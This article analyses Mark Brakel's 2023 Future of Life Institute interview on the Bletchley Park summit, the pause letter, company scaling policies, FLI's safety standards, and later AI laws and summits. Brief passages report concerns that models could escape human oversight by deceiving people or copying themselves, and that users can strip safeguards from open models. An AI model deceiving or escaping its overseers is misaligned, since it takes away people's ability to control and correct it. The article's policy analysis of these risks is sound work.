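# Mark Brakel's 2023 interview on the Bletchley Park summit and the EU AI Act

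## The interview, the Future of Life Institute and the pause letter

Mark Brakel is director of policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies. His 109-minute interview on the institute's podcast, *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit and the Future of AI Policy* (2023), came while the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the European Union was negotiating the final form of its AI Act. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI three days earlier. Brakel gave his view of all three and set out the rules he wanted governments to write next.

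Brakel and the host, Gus Docker, recorded the interview on the morning of 2 November 2023, the second and last day of the summit, and FLI published it on 17 November. Brakel could therefore report only on the first day, as he told Docker. Docker, who also works for FLI, asked many sceptical questions, but near the end he remarked that they had both taken a few things for granted, including that AI was advancing quickly and could be dangerous. FLI also had a stake in the summit. It had addressed *FLI Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* to the prime minister, with Brakel as the contact. The interview is therefore good evidence of what FLI's policy lead believed and wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what the summit achieved. The machine transcript on FLI's podcast page also garbles names (Brakel becomes "Brockle").

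### The institute and its policy director

FLI was founded in 2014. One of its founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in a 2025 interview that human-level AI then looked decades away, which made the subject "pleasantly abstract". In 2015 FLI held a conference that Brakel calls arguably the first on AI safety, and funded what Aguirre describes as the first grants for technical safety research. A second meeting in 2017 produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines for developing AI. FLI is funded by donations, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor in 2023, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

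Aguirre recalled that in those early years FLI could get the heads of the AI labs into one room, smiling and agreeing with each other. He dates FLI's turn towards advocacy to the 2023 pause letter. FLI had taken positions before, such as opposing autonomous weapons, but those had not conflicted so directly with what the AI companies wanted to do.

Brakel joined the institute in about spring 2021. *Mark BRAKEL* (2025), a contributor's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists his earlier jobs as policy adviser with the Dutch government and diplomat in Iraq, after degrees at Oxford and Johns Hopkins. He has also briefed the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons and the defence committee of the German Bundestag, according to AIDAQ's speaker profile, *Mark Brakel*. His background shows in the interview, where he talks far more about embassies, departments and civil servants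 than about algorithms. One of his longest examples is a Dutch scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm to look for child benefit fraud, with second nationality among its inputs, and forced wrongly accused families to repay up to ten years of benefits at once.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

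During the pause, the labs would write shared safety protocols with independent experts, subject to outside audit. The letter also listed measures for governments to introduce: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certificates, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. This list is the part of the letter closest to Brakel's job.

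FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, a copy FLI made on 5 May shows 27,565, and the total has since reached 31,810. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Brakel were among those who signed.

The letter leaked before its release date, and pranksters added false names to it. FLI admitted this on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), where it also answered its critics. Four AI experts whose work the letter cited had told Reuters they were concerned about how it was used. Critics often complained that talk of runaway machines distracted from existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. FLI replied that people can work on both, and pointed to its support for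 the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading AI claims. This fairly describes FLI's lobbying, but the pause itself would have left every existing system in use.

FLI told those who thought human-level AI was hype that it assumed otherwise but might be wrong. It added that current systems could do damage anyway, because researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons instead.

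The practical objections were harder to meet. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter demanded a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. In its FAQs, FLI suggested a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which most researchers treat as a fair proxy for how powerful the model is. A threshold would define which training runs counted, but it would not help anyone find a lab that carried on in secret.

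Another worry was that other countries would use the pause to catch up. FLI answered that six months was too short for that, but conceded in the same document that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was therefore too short to achieve its purpose on its own, though FLI said it hoped the proposal would help channel political will.

No lab paused. In a newsletter that September titled *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI wrote that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between the companies had, if anything, intensified. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies.

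Governments acted more than the companies did. In its six-month review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023), FLI listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU law. Signatories disagreed about how significant this was. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved that officials had stepped up. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and noted that no new laws had passed.

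FLI credits its letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". This is FLI's assessment of its own campaign, and it is hard to confirm from the timing, since ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter and officials had their own reasons to pay attention. Brakel himself offered another cause, telling Docker that something had changed especially after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, left Google and met the president of the European Commission. The letter probably helped, but nobody has shown how much.

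### How Brakel read the year

Brakel was surprised by how quickly governments took up AI safety. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he "would have laughed you out of the room" if you had told him in February 2023 that he would be at a government summit on AI safety by November, with more summits to follow. Only expert-level civil servants used to discuss AI governance, he said, but now it sometimes reached heads of government, and he ranked it, with some hesitation, among their top five issues. Two weeks before the summit, he had sat in the British embassy in Washington while diplomats explained AI safety to American agencies, and he assumed other embassies were doing the same. Once a bureaucracy starts working on an issue, he said, it can do far more than a small community of academics.

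Brakel concluded that campaigners should be ambitious and stop settling for the lowest common denominator. This conclusion is less well supported than the observation behind it, because a jump in attention is poor evidence that laws will follow. Brakel himself said that, for all the pomp, the summit had created no enforcement agency and no hard law. Docker then cited climate change as an example of strong rhetoric and too little action.

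### Too slow, or too soon

Brakel argues for starting policy work early because democracies need time to deliberate, and then to set up a department and hire people who understand the subject. He says they have to do this "way before you get to the cliff edge". When he joined FLI, many people in AI safety told him that policy could wait. They expected that researchers would carry on for some years, and that when the systems became terribly dangerous, somebody would put a paper online, call the government and consider the problem solved. Brakel found this "deeply frustrating".

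Docker put to Brakel one of the objections he hears most often, that policy is too slow to matter because AI systems will have moved on by the time a law takes effect. Brakel agreed that there is potentially a massive problem if AI runs out of control before policymakers are ready, but he thought it irrational to stop working on policy for that reason. He favored putting policies on the books, hoping they come in time, and pursuing technical safety alongside them. This is a sound bet, provided there is a decent chance that dangerous systems arrive late enough for the policies to be in place.

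It answers only half of the question, because a law can come into force well before any disaster and still describe the technology of three years ago. Brakel addressed that problem half an hour later, when Docker complained about how much in draft laws depends on words like "reasonable" and "proportional". Brakel wanted the vagueness, which he called "constructive ambiguity". He thought lawmakers should set a norm broad enough to cover risks that nobody has foreseen, so that they don't have to start again each time one appears. He expected most companies to obey it without a judge telling them to. He admitted that companies also need some certainty about what the law requires, but did not say where to strike the balance.

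Docker also raised the opposite worry, that governments are rushing and will write bad rules before anyone has a full view of the risks. Brakel responded by asking what people want AI for. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is hugely important to biology and did not need the kind of scaling that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pursue. If regulators target the riskiest systems and leave narrow ones like this alone, he argued, society keeps most of the benefits: "you can have your cake and eat it". This is true only if narrow systems provide most of the benefits. Someone who expects big general models to do the science will see any delay to them as a serious loss. Brakel also addressed lost benefits rather than the ill-informed rules Docker had asked about.

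Later in the conversation Brakel gave a better argument, that an overly strict AI law is easier to fix than a weak one. A first law attracts political energy and press coverage that a revision does not, so lawmakers who leave out something big may not get another chance to add it. If they are too strict, the result is a delay, perhaps of a couple of decades, until someone rolls the law back. Docker objected that regulations are hard to get rid of too, and he had a point, because if parliaments seldom reopen laws, they will seldom reopen strict ones. Brakel said "True" but replied that anyone who sees a substantial risk of extinction should tolerate some delay. His whole argument depends on that probability, and a listener who puts it near zero has little reason to accept the rest.

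Brakel's belief that governments lack expertise also explains his career advice. Docker asked where someone new to AI safety should go, and Brakel recommended government. He reasoned that one more person would add less at the companies, which already had safety teams, while governments had only just begun to pay attention and would be hiring. He also spoke well of academia and of the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. His other reason for favoring government was that he thought the profit motive had taken over in many of the companies, "perhaps not all", with billions pouring into the industry since early 2023. He compared their staff to employees at Exxon or Shell, who may worry sincerely about the climate while the company operates as before, and saw no reason why AI staff should have more power.

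Fortune (2026) reported on a July 2026 letter in which researchers at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, more than 1,000 company employees asked for a slowdown option. Their appeal to the government fits Brakel's view that they can change little from within. But such a letter is influential because of who signs it, and the comparison with oil companies leaves out that kind of influence.

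### From six months to a prohibition

FLI's demands have grown a good deal since 2023. In the 2025 interview with Filan, Aguirre still wanted a pause, and also mandatory licences for frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. He also wanted no superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without something like provable guarantees of safety. *Our Position on AI*, the institute's standing policy, also combines a pause on frontier experiments with a moratorium on superintelligence.

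In autumn 2025 FLI took the second of these to the public. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. FLI lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Futurism noted that Musk did not sign this time. The new demand is narrower than the pause letter's, which would have stopped every lab's next big model, because it applies only to superintelligence. It is also tougher, because it has no end date and only governments can impose a prohibition.

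The campaign appealed to a different public with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. About 40 organisations have endorsed it, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. For a meeting in New Orleans that January, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), FLI had written a preamble about a "race to replace" people, first as carers and companions and then in most jobs, and warned of its effects on childhood, family and faith. The institute also published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and the wording of such pairs can strongly affect the result, so the poll is better evidence of a mood than of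 support for any particular law.

Brakel has kept his post since the interview. The Singapore biography of April 2025 gives him the same title as in 2023, and on 28 September 2026 he responded, as FLI's Global Director of Policy, to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. In his response, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), he asked for "independent, binding oversight". He also wanted countries to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, until research has made it safe. He warned that governments must not give the companies a liability shield in return.

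One of his requests addresses the gap that Fortune had found in the pause letter. Brakel urged countries to invest more in hardware verification, technology that could enable an AI deal that includes both China and the United States. Three years earlier, in the 2023 interview, he had already talked about advanced chips that someone could switch off in large clusters without seeing what they were computing.

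FLI's leaders have begun to campaign against a single company, Anthropic. On 18 November 2026 the institute announced in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that Tegmark and Aguirre had signed a statement against the company, alongside the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Musk's company xAI. In 2023 FLI had asked all the labs to stop together, but Aguirre now wanted Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors do the same.

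## Company safety promises or binding law

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Brakel's interview, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's own promise to tie further development or release of its models to safety measures. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, and spelled out levels 2 and 3 but left level 4 and above mostly blank because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

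Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards in time for a launch, that other companies would copy it, and that governments might eventually turn the shared practice into law.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Docker raised the argument made by the RSP's defenders that something more comprehensive might be better but is probably unattainable, so people should accept what is politically feasible. Brakel called the RSP a "helpful commitment" that would help policymakers set rules, but he also found it very narrow. It did not require anyone to register a model, and it left open who pays if a model causes massive harm. He said it was also limited by commercial pressure, because a company has to make a profit to stay in business and so needs enforced rules that apply to its competitors too.

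Brakel's description of the RSP was, if anything, too generous. He called it a promise not to release a model if "someone independently verifies" a significant risk of misuse, but FLI's own comparison of governance proposals, dated three days earlier, marks the RSP as lacking third-party audits.

On feasibility, Brakel replied that politics was moving so fast that he was "not sure if now is the time for pragmatism". This was a forecast about governments, and the two sides could agree on most other things. Since a parliament can always legislate on top of a company's policy, the RSP was a problem for Brakel only if politicians accepted it as a substitute for legislation.

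Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, was harsher. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies before the summit. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares (2023) judged none of the policies he read close to adequate, though he ranked Anthropic's best and Meta's worst. He welcomed companies naming conditions for a pause as a first step, but thought they should hold still unless they had a pressing reason to go on, rather than scale up unless something went wrong. His colleague Matthew Gray added that such documents contain little that a reader can grade, and questioned whether it matters that one company offers at most $15,000 for finding a bug and another $20,000. He recommended looking at track records instead.

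### FLI's scorecard

Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), dated 30 October, nevertheless graded documents, giving 17 proposals a tick or a cross on each of 12 questions. Seven concern what a proposal would require: safety measures of any kind, registration, third-party audits, proof of safety from the developer, numerical limits on risk, liability, and limits on computing power. Three concern exemptions for open-source models, large language models and military AI. The other two are whether the proposal calls for an international regulator and whether it refrains from calling for AI to replace humanity.

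FLI gives the RSP 5 ticks, Biden's executive order 6, the compromise text of the EU AI Act 8, and its own Safety Standards Policy (SSP) 11. The order beats the RSP only on registration. The EU text gains ticks for audits, the burden of proof and an international body, but loses one for exempting military AI. The SSP's one cross is for compute limits.

FLI chose the questions and graded its own proposal, so its high score is unsurprising. The only proposal with all 12 ticks is "Shut it All Down", an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute. The scorecard therefore measures how much a proposal would restrict AI, and its totals are of little use to a reader who doubts that stricter is better. The RSP gets four of its five ticks for things it does not do, such as exempting open-source models or advocating the replacement of humanity.

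A tick on the scorecard also shows only that a proposal includes a measure. Biden's order has a tick for registration, yet Brakel told Docker that the order gave most of the enforcement work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that "can't enforce anything". FLI included no column for how likely a proposal was to be adopted, which was the defenders' entire argument. The scorecard is useful as a checklist of what the RSP left out, and Brakel was right about those omissions.

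### The Safety Standards Policy

FLI took over Anthropic's idea of four levels and attached legal requirements to them. Training compute is given in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

| Level | What puts a model there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible potential for harm, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful, such as unreliable instructions for a bioweapon | Registration with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
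| 3 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 4 | 10²⁷ FLOP, or the potential to enable AI that does all economically valuable mental work as well as human experts | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its specifications |

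Either compute or capability alone is enough to put a model on a level. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, for a total of 4×10¹⁹ a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run uses about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the model on level 3 regardless of its capabilities. If the same chips run for a full year, the total reaches about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, crossing the level 4 threshold after about 290 days.

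The great advantage of a compute trigger is that a regulator can do this calculation before the training run starts. Capabilities are much harder to know in advance, although FLI wanted the authorities to approve a safety plan before training. A company that expected its model to stay at level 2 could learn only after building it that the model had passed that level.

The level 4 requirements would have come close to a ban. The formal proof had to cover "alignment with human values", and in 2023 nobody had a formal specification of human values to check a model against. Until the international agency existed, a level 4 system would also have needed approval from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could have vetoed an American company's model. FLI marked its own proposal as having no compute limits, but the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold would have worked much like a limit.

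FLI also wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet these standards while governments enacted them. Anthropic's RSP let development continue as long as the company itself considered it safe.

### The rules Brakel wanted most

When Docker asked for his favourite regulatory tool, Brakel chose compulsory risk identification, which would require companies to work out what harm their systems could do and publish the answer. He gave the example of Facebook, which he said knew that its newsfeed algorithm caused mental health problems among girls and young women and never told the public. He expected publicity to be the main incentive, with liability as a backup, because a company that has announced a danger to its own customers will tell its safety team to "work twice as hard".

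Brakel also saw why a company's lawyers would hate compulsory disclosure, since anyone who later sues could use a published list of risks as evidence. But the threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason not to look for risks at all, so disclosure works only if somebody else can check what the company should have found.

Brakel wanted audits. He hoped the word "evals", the field's shorthand for evaluations, would die "very quickly", because an evaluation can be any test of anything. He said he could evaluate Docker's height and still not have evaluated the right thing. In an audit, as in finance, an independent party checks a company against set measures, and Brakel wanted companies that fail to be punished. Docker pointed out that somebody would have to develop those measures, probably through research on evaluations, and Brakel agreed.

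It has proved hard to determine how dangerous a model is. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they end. An auditor with legal powers would face the same problem, and AI auditors would first have to agree on standards comparable to those used in financial auditing.

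FLI was stricter on liability than Brakel sounded in the interview. Under the SSP, the developer of any model above level 1 would be liable for harm that the model or its derivatives contributed to, even if someone had stolen the model. This would give companies a strong reason to guard their models. It would also make releasing a capable open model very risky, because the developer would remain responsible for what strangers did with it.

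Brakel called open release possibly the toughest question in AI governance. Some of its supporters fear that regulation will shut out everyone except a few American and Chinese companies, and others fear surveillance and private control. Their opponents fear that North Korea or a terrorist group will get hold of a dangerous system. Brakel thought many of these people could agree once they saw that most open models would face no restrictions. He wanted limits on publishing the most dangerous ones, as with nuclear weapon designs. He also recommended an analysis by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who argued that Meta's enthusiasm for openness probably had commercial motives.

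Docker objected that if anonymous people upload models to decentralised networks, there is no company for a regulator to act against. Brakel's best answer was that training a powerful system takes a lot of money and computing power, so few people can do it in secret. That holds for the first release, but once a model is out, copying it costs almost nothing, and users can remove its safeguards with some extra training.

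Compute rules have a similar weakness. Brakel wanted governments to find out who owns large amounts of computing power, which he thought they did not know, and he took hard caps on training runs seriously. Docker objected that a gaming PC could one day train a model as capable as GPT-4. Faster chips could make this possible by letting more people perform the same number of operations, which would make a cap harder to police. Better algorithms could also make it possible by reducing the number of operations needed, so that a dangerous model could stay under the cap. FLI had planned for better algorithms by allowing the international agency to lower the compute thresholds.

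Brakel conceded that compute limits would not last, but defended them as a way to give legislators more time. He also argued that governments can influence how hardware spreads. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips, sold to anyone who could pay until the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on restrictions. The restrictions are a good example of governments controlling a few suppliers, but they do not help with chips that people already own.

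Rich companies could satisfy all these rules more easily than poor ones. Docker asked whether the leading companies wanted regulation because it would keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Brakel worried about this "somewhat" and compared AI with medicine, where your grandmother can no longer sell a potion and claim that it cures people. Licensing has concentrated the drug industry, and society accepts this because the drugs tend to work. The comparison justifies some concentration, but it doesn't settle the worry about capture, which depends on who writes the rules, because drug companies lobby too.

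Docker then imagined one or two permitted models, run by companies in partnership with a government. Brakel admitted that nobody can both limit powerful systems and let everyone use them. He wanted several governments to oversee such systems together, as openly as possible. This would spread the power among states, though most people would still not hold it.

### The record of company promises

Defenders of the RSP can point to real results. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and in May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the non-profit that first proposed the idea. Eight of the policies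 had conditions for halting development. Like FLI's ticks, this figure counts what the policies contain, and some of the conditions are much firmer than others.

Anthropic has also revised its own policy eight times since 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it moved its full evaluations from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had interfered with better testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring its level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but a company that can change its standard just as it has to meet it is in a very different position from one that answers to a regulator.

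The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change and quoted an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures. Neither condition applies in a close race against a careless rival, where the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raised the question of how far Anthropic had benefited from people who believed the old promises.

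Brakel had predicted this in 2023, when he said that competition would limit what a company could promise on its own. Anthropic now agrees, writing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer. But its reasons for retreating also include slow government action and an "anti-regulatory political climate," which the pragmatists had warned of.

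*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which FLI's leaders joined in November 2026, publicly accused Anthropic of this retreat. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that it was published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They say that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to court investors, and that it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

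The pledges did become weaker, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published a long explanation and a changelog. The charge about lobbying is the same worry about regulatory capture that Docker raised in 2023, and this time three of FLI's senior people signed it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that a responsible company can lead its competitors to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own account.

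There is better evidence that companies sometimes make sacrifices. Three days after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Tegmark commended it for refusing an ultimatum from the US Department of War over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He added in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) that basic rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". OpenAI voluntarily paused training in August and September 2026. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, which is where self-improvement would happen.

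Companies have kept some smaller promises too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company met a goal for testing its own safeguards. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

### What became of American law

Brakel considered the executive order the most important of the American measures under way in 2023. It required companies to test their models by attacking them and to share the results with the government. He also liked its range, from housing discrimination to dangerous DNA synthesis, because it showed that one instrument could cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. He still wanted Congress to pass a law, and events proved him right when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

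When Docker asked about the AI bill that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing, Brakel replied that it "doesn't exist yet". Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, but no comprehensive bill followed. In November 2026 Amodei was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". His five principles include speed limits on self-improvement, as well as risk assessments and audits, two of the tools that Brakel had asked for three years earlier, but they do not include liability.

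Brakel had also called AI policy "remarkably bipartisan", reasoning that both parties regretted having left social media alone. Later events partly support him. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the parties have not agreed on what to pass, and the binding law Brakel wanted depends on that agreement.

California and New York have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as FLI's level 3. The law, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. The developer must also explain which thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers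 to publish such a framework.

This is close to Brakel's favourite tool, but narrower, because the Facebook harms he complained of would not count as catastrophic. It also draws partly on the companies' policies, as the defenders of the RSP had hoped. The words "comply with" matter most because they make it illegal in California for a company to ignore its own framework, though it can still write an easy one. Anthropic handles such duties in separate compliance documents, so the RSP itself remains voluntary.

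## The Bletchley Park summit: what Brakel reported and what followed

On 10 September 2023, seven weeks before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a draft of the declaration it hoped governments would adopt there. Countries signing it would recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe through accidents, misuse or structural problems, and that preventing one requires careful regulation. They would also agree to meet every six months, require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, and set up a working group to design a global agency for AI. FLI wanted the group's blueprint ready for the next summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024. It also urged the British hosts to invite China.

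At Bletchley Park the governments accepted most of FLI's description of the danger and very little of its remedy.

| What FLI asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the risks are potentially catastrophic | 28 countries and the EU agreed to one |
| A summit every six months | South Korea hosted one six months later, but the gaps then grew to 9, 12 and 16 months |
| China's presence | China joined the declaration and says it attended both days, but it did not join the testing statement |
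| Compulsory independent audits before release | Ten countries and the EU accepted a role in outside testing, without making it compulsory |
| A working group to design a global agency | The declaration has no such group |

### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), dated 1 November, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Brakel called this shared understanding a milestone, which is fair, since the United States and China both endorsed it.

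The countries' commitments were much weaker than their assessment of the risks. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024, and no government faced a penalty for ignoring the others.

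Brakel also reported that the US commerce secretary had announced an American AI safety institute on the first day. He saw this as part of a movement by states to do their own safety research instead of leaving it to companies. Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute on the second day.

The interview was too early to cover the second day's main result, a statement on testing. In the statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries. The tests would take place before and after release and cover dangers to national security and society. Ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In its press release that day, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible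 for deciding whether their models were safe.

This was the closest the summit came to the audits that FLI wanted. But it gave no government the power to demand a model, because the leaders promised only to act within their existing laws. Auditors would also need shared testing standards, which the leaders left to be developed "in due course".

Some critics thought the summit too narrow. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, had told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that he was sidelining the workers and communities most affected by AI in favour of big companies and remote dangers. They were right about the agenda, since the declaration mentions bias, privacy and employment but its programme of future work covers only frontier risks. FLI had suggested a session on harms that had already happened, with speakers on the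 Dutch child benefit scandal and on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

Others thought the summit was hollow because it did not slow down any training runs. At Bletchley Park, Brakel walked past a protest by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. He told Docker on the Future of Life Institute podcast that people had a right to be upset about how little they had been consulted. He did not think people had a general right to vote on new technology, since nobody could have held a global ballot on the wheel. But he thought developers needed other people's permission when their work carried a risk of extinction.

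### Was China in the room?

Brakel told Docker that Britain had at first invited the Chinese government only for the first day, but had extended the invitation to the second day about three days before they spoke. He thought this was significant because the second day was smaller and Sunak was chairing it.

The Japan Times reported that the Chinese science ministry later said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the senior meeting on the second day. But Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph. British officials declined to explain why. Brakel was probably right that China was admitted, but wrong to expect much from its attendance, because China had no part in the meeting's only agreement.

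He had hoped that having both China and the United States present would keep them from starting rival processes, each with its own group of nations. "We can't really afford" two or three of them, he said. The testing statement was already a small step toward separate processes, since its participants planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests". Such caution is understandable because anyone who tests a model's ability to hack computers learns things that a rival would like to know. The same concern will apply to any future testing agreement that includes both countries.

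Brakel said he would "like to think" that the summit was a turning point, but that the next one would show whether countries could agree on the enforcement agencies and hard law that were still missing.

### From safety to impact

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was the high point of the series for anyone who shared Brakel's concerns. The leaders who had backed the testing statement agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes. A larger group of ministers, from 27 countries and the EU, described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they worried that models could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to identify thresholds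 at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. China did not join their statement.

The Paris summit statement of February 2025, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not include those thresholds. In its one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. They gave more space to access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and a new platform for public-interest AI. China was among the 58 countries that signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, but The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign.

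The United States and Britain, which had founded the first safety institutes, refused to sign the statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain's objection was closer to Brakel's concerns, but its refusal meant that the host of the first summit had not signed.

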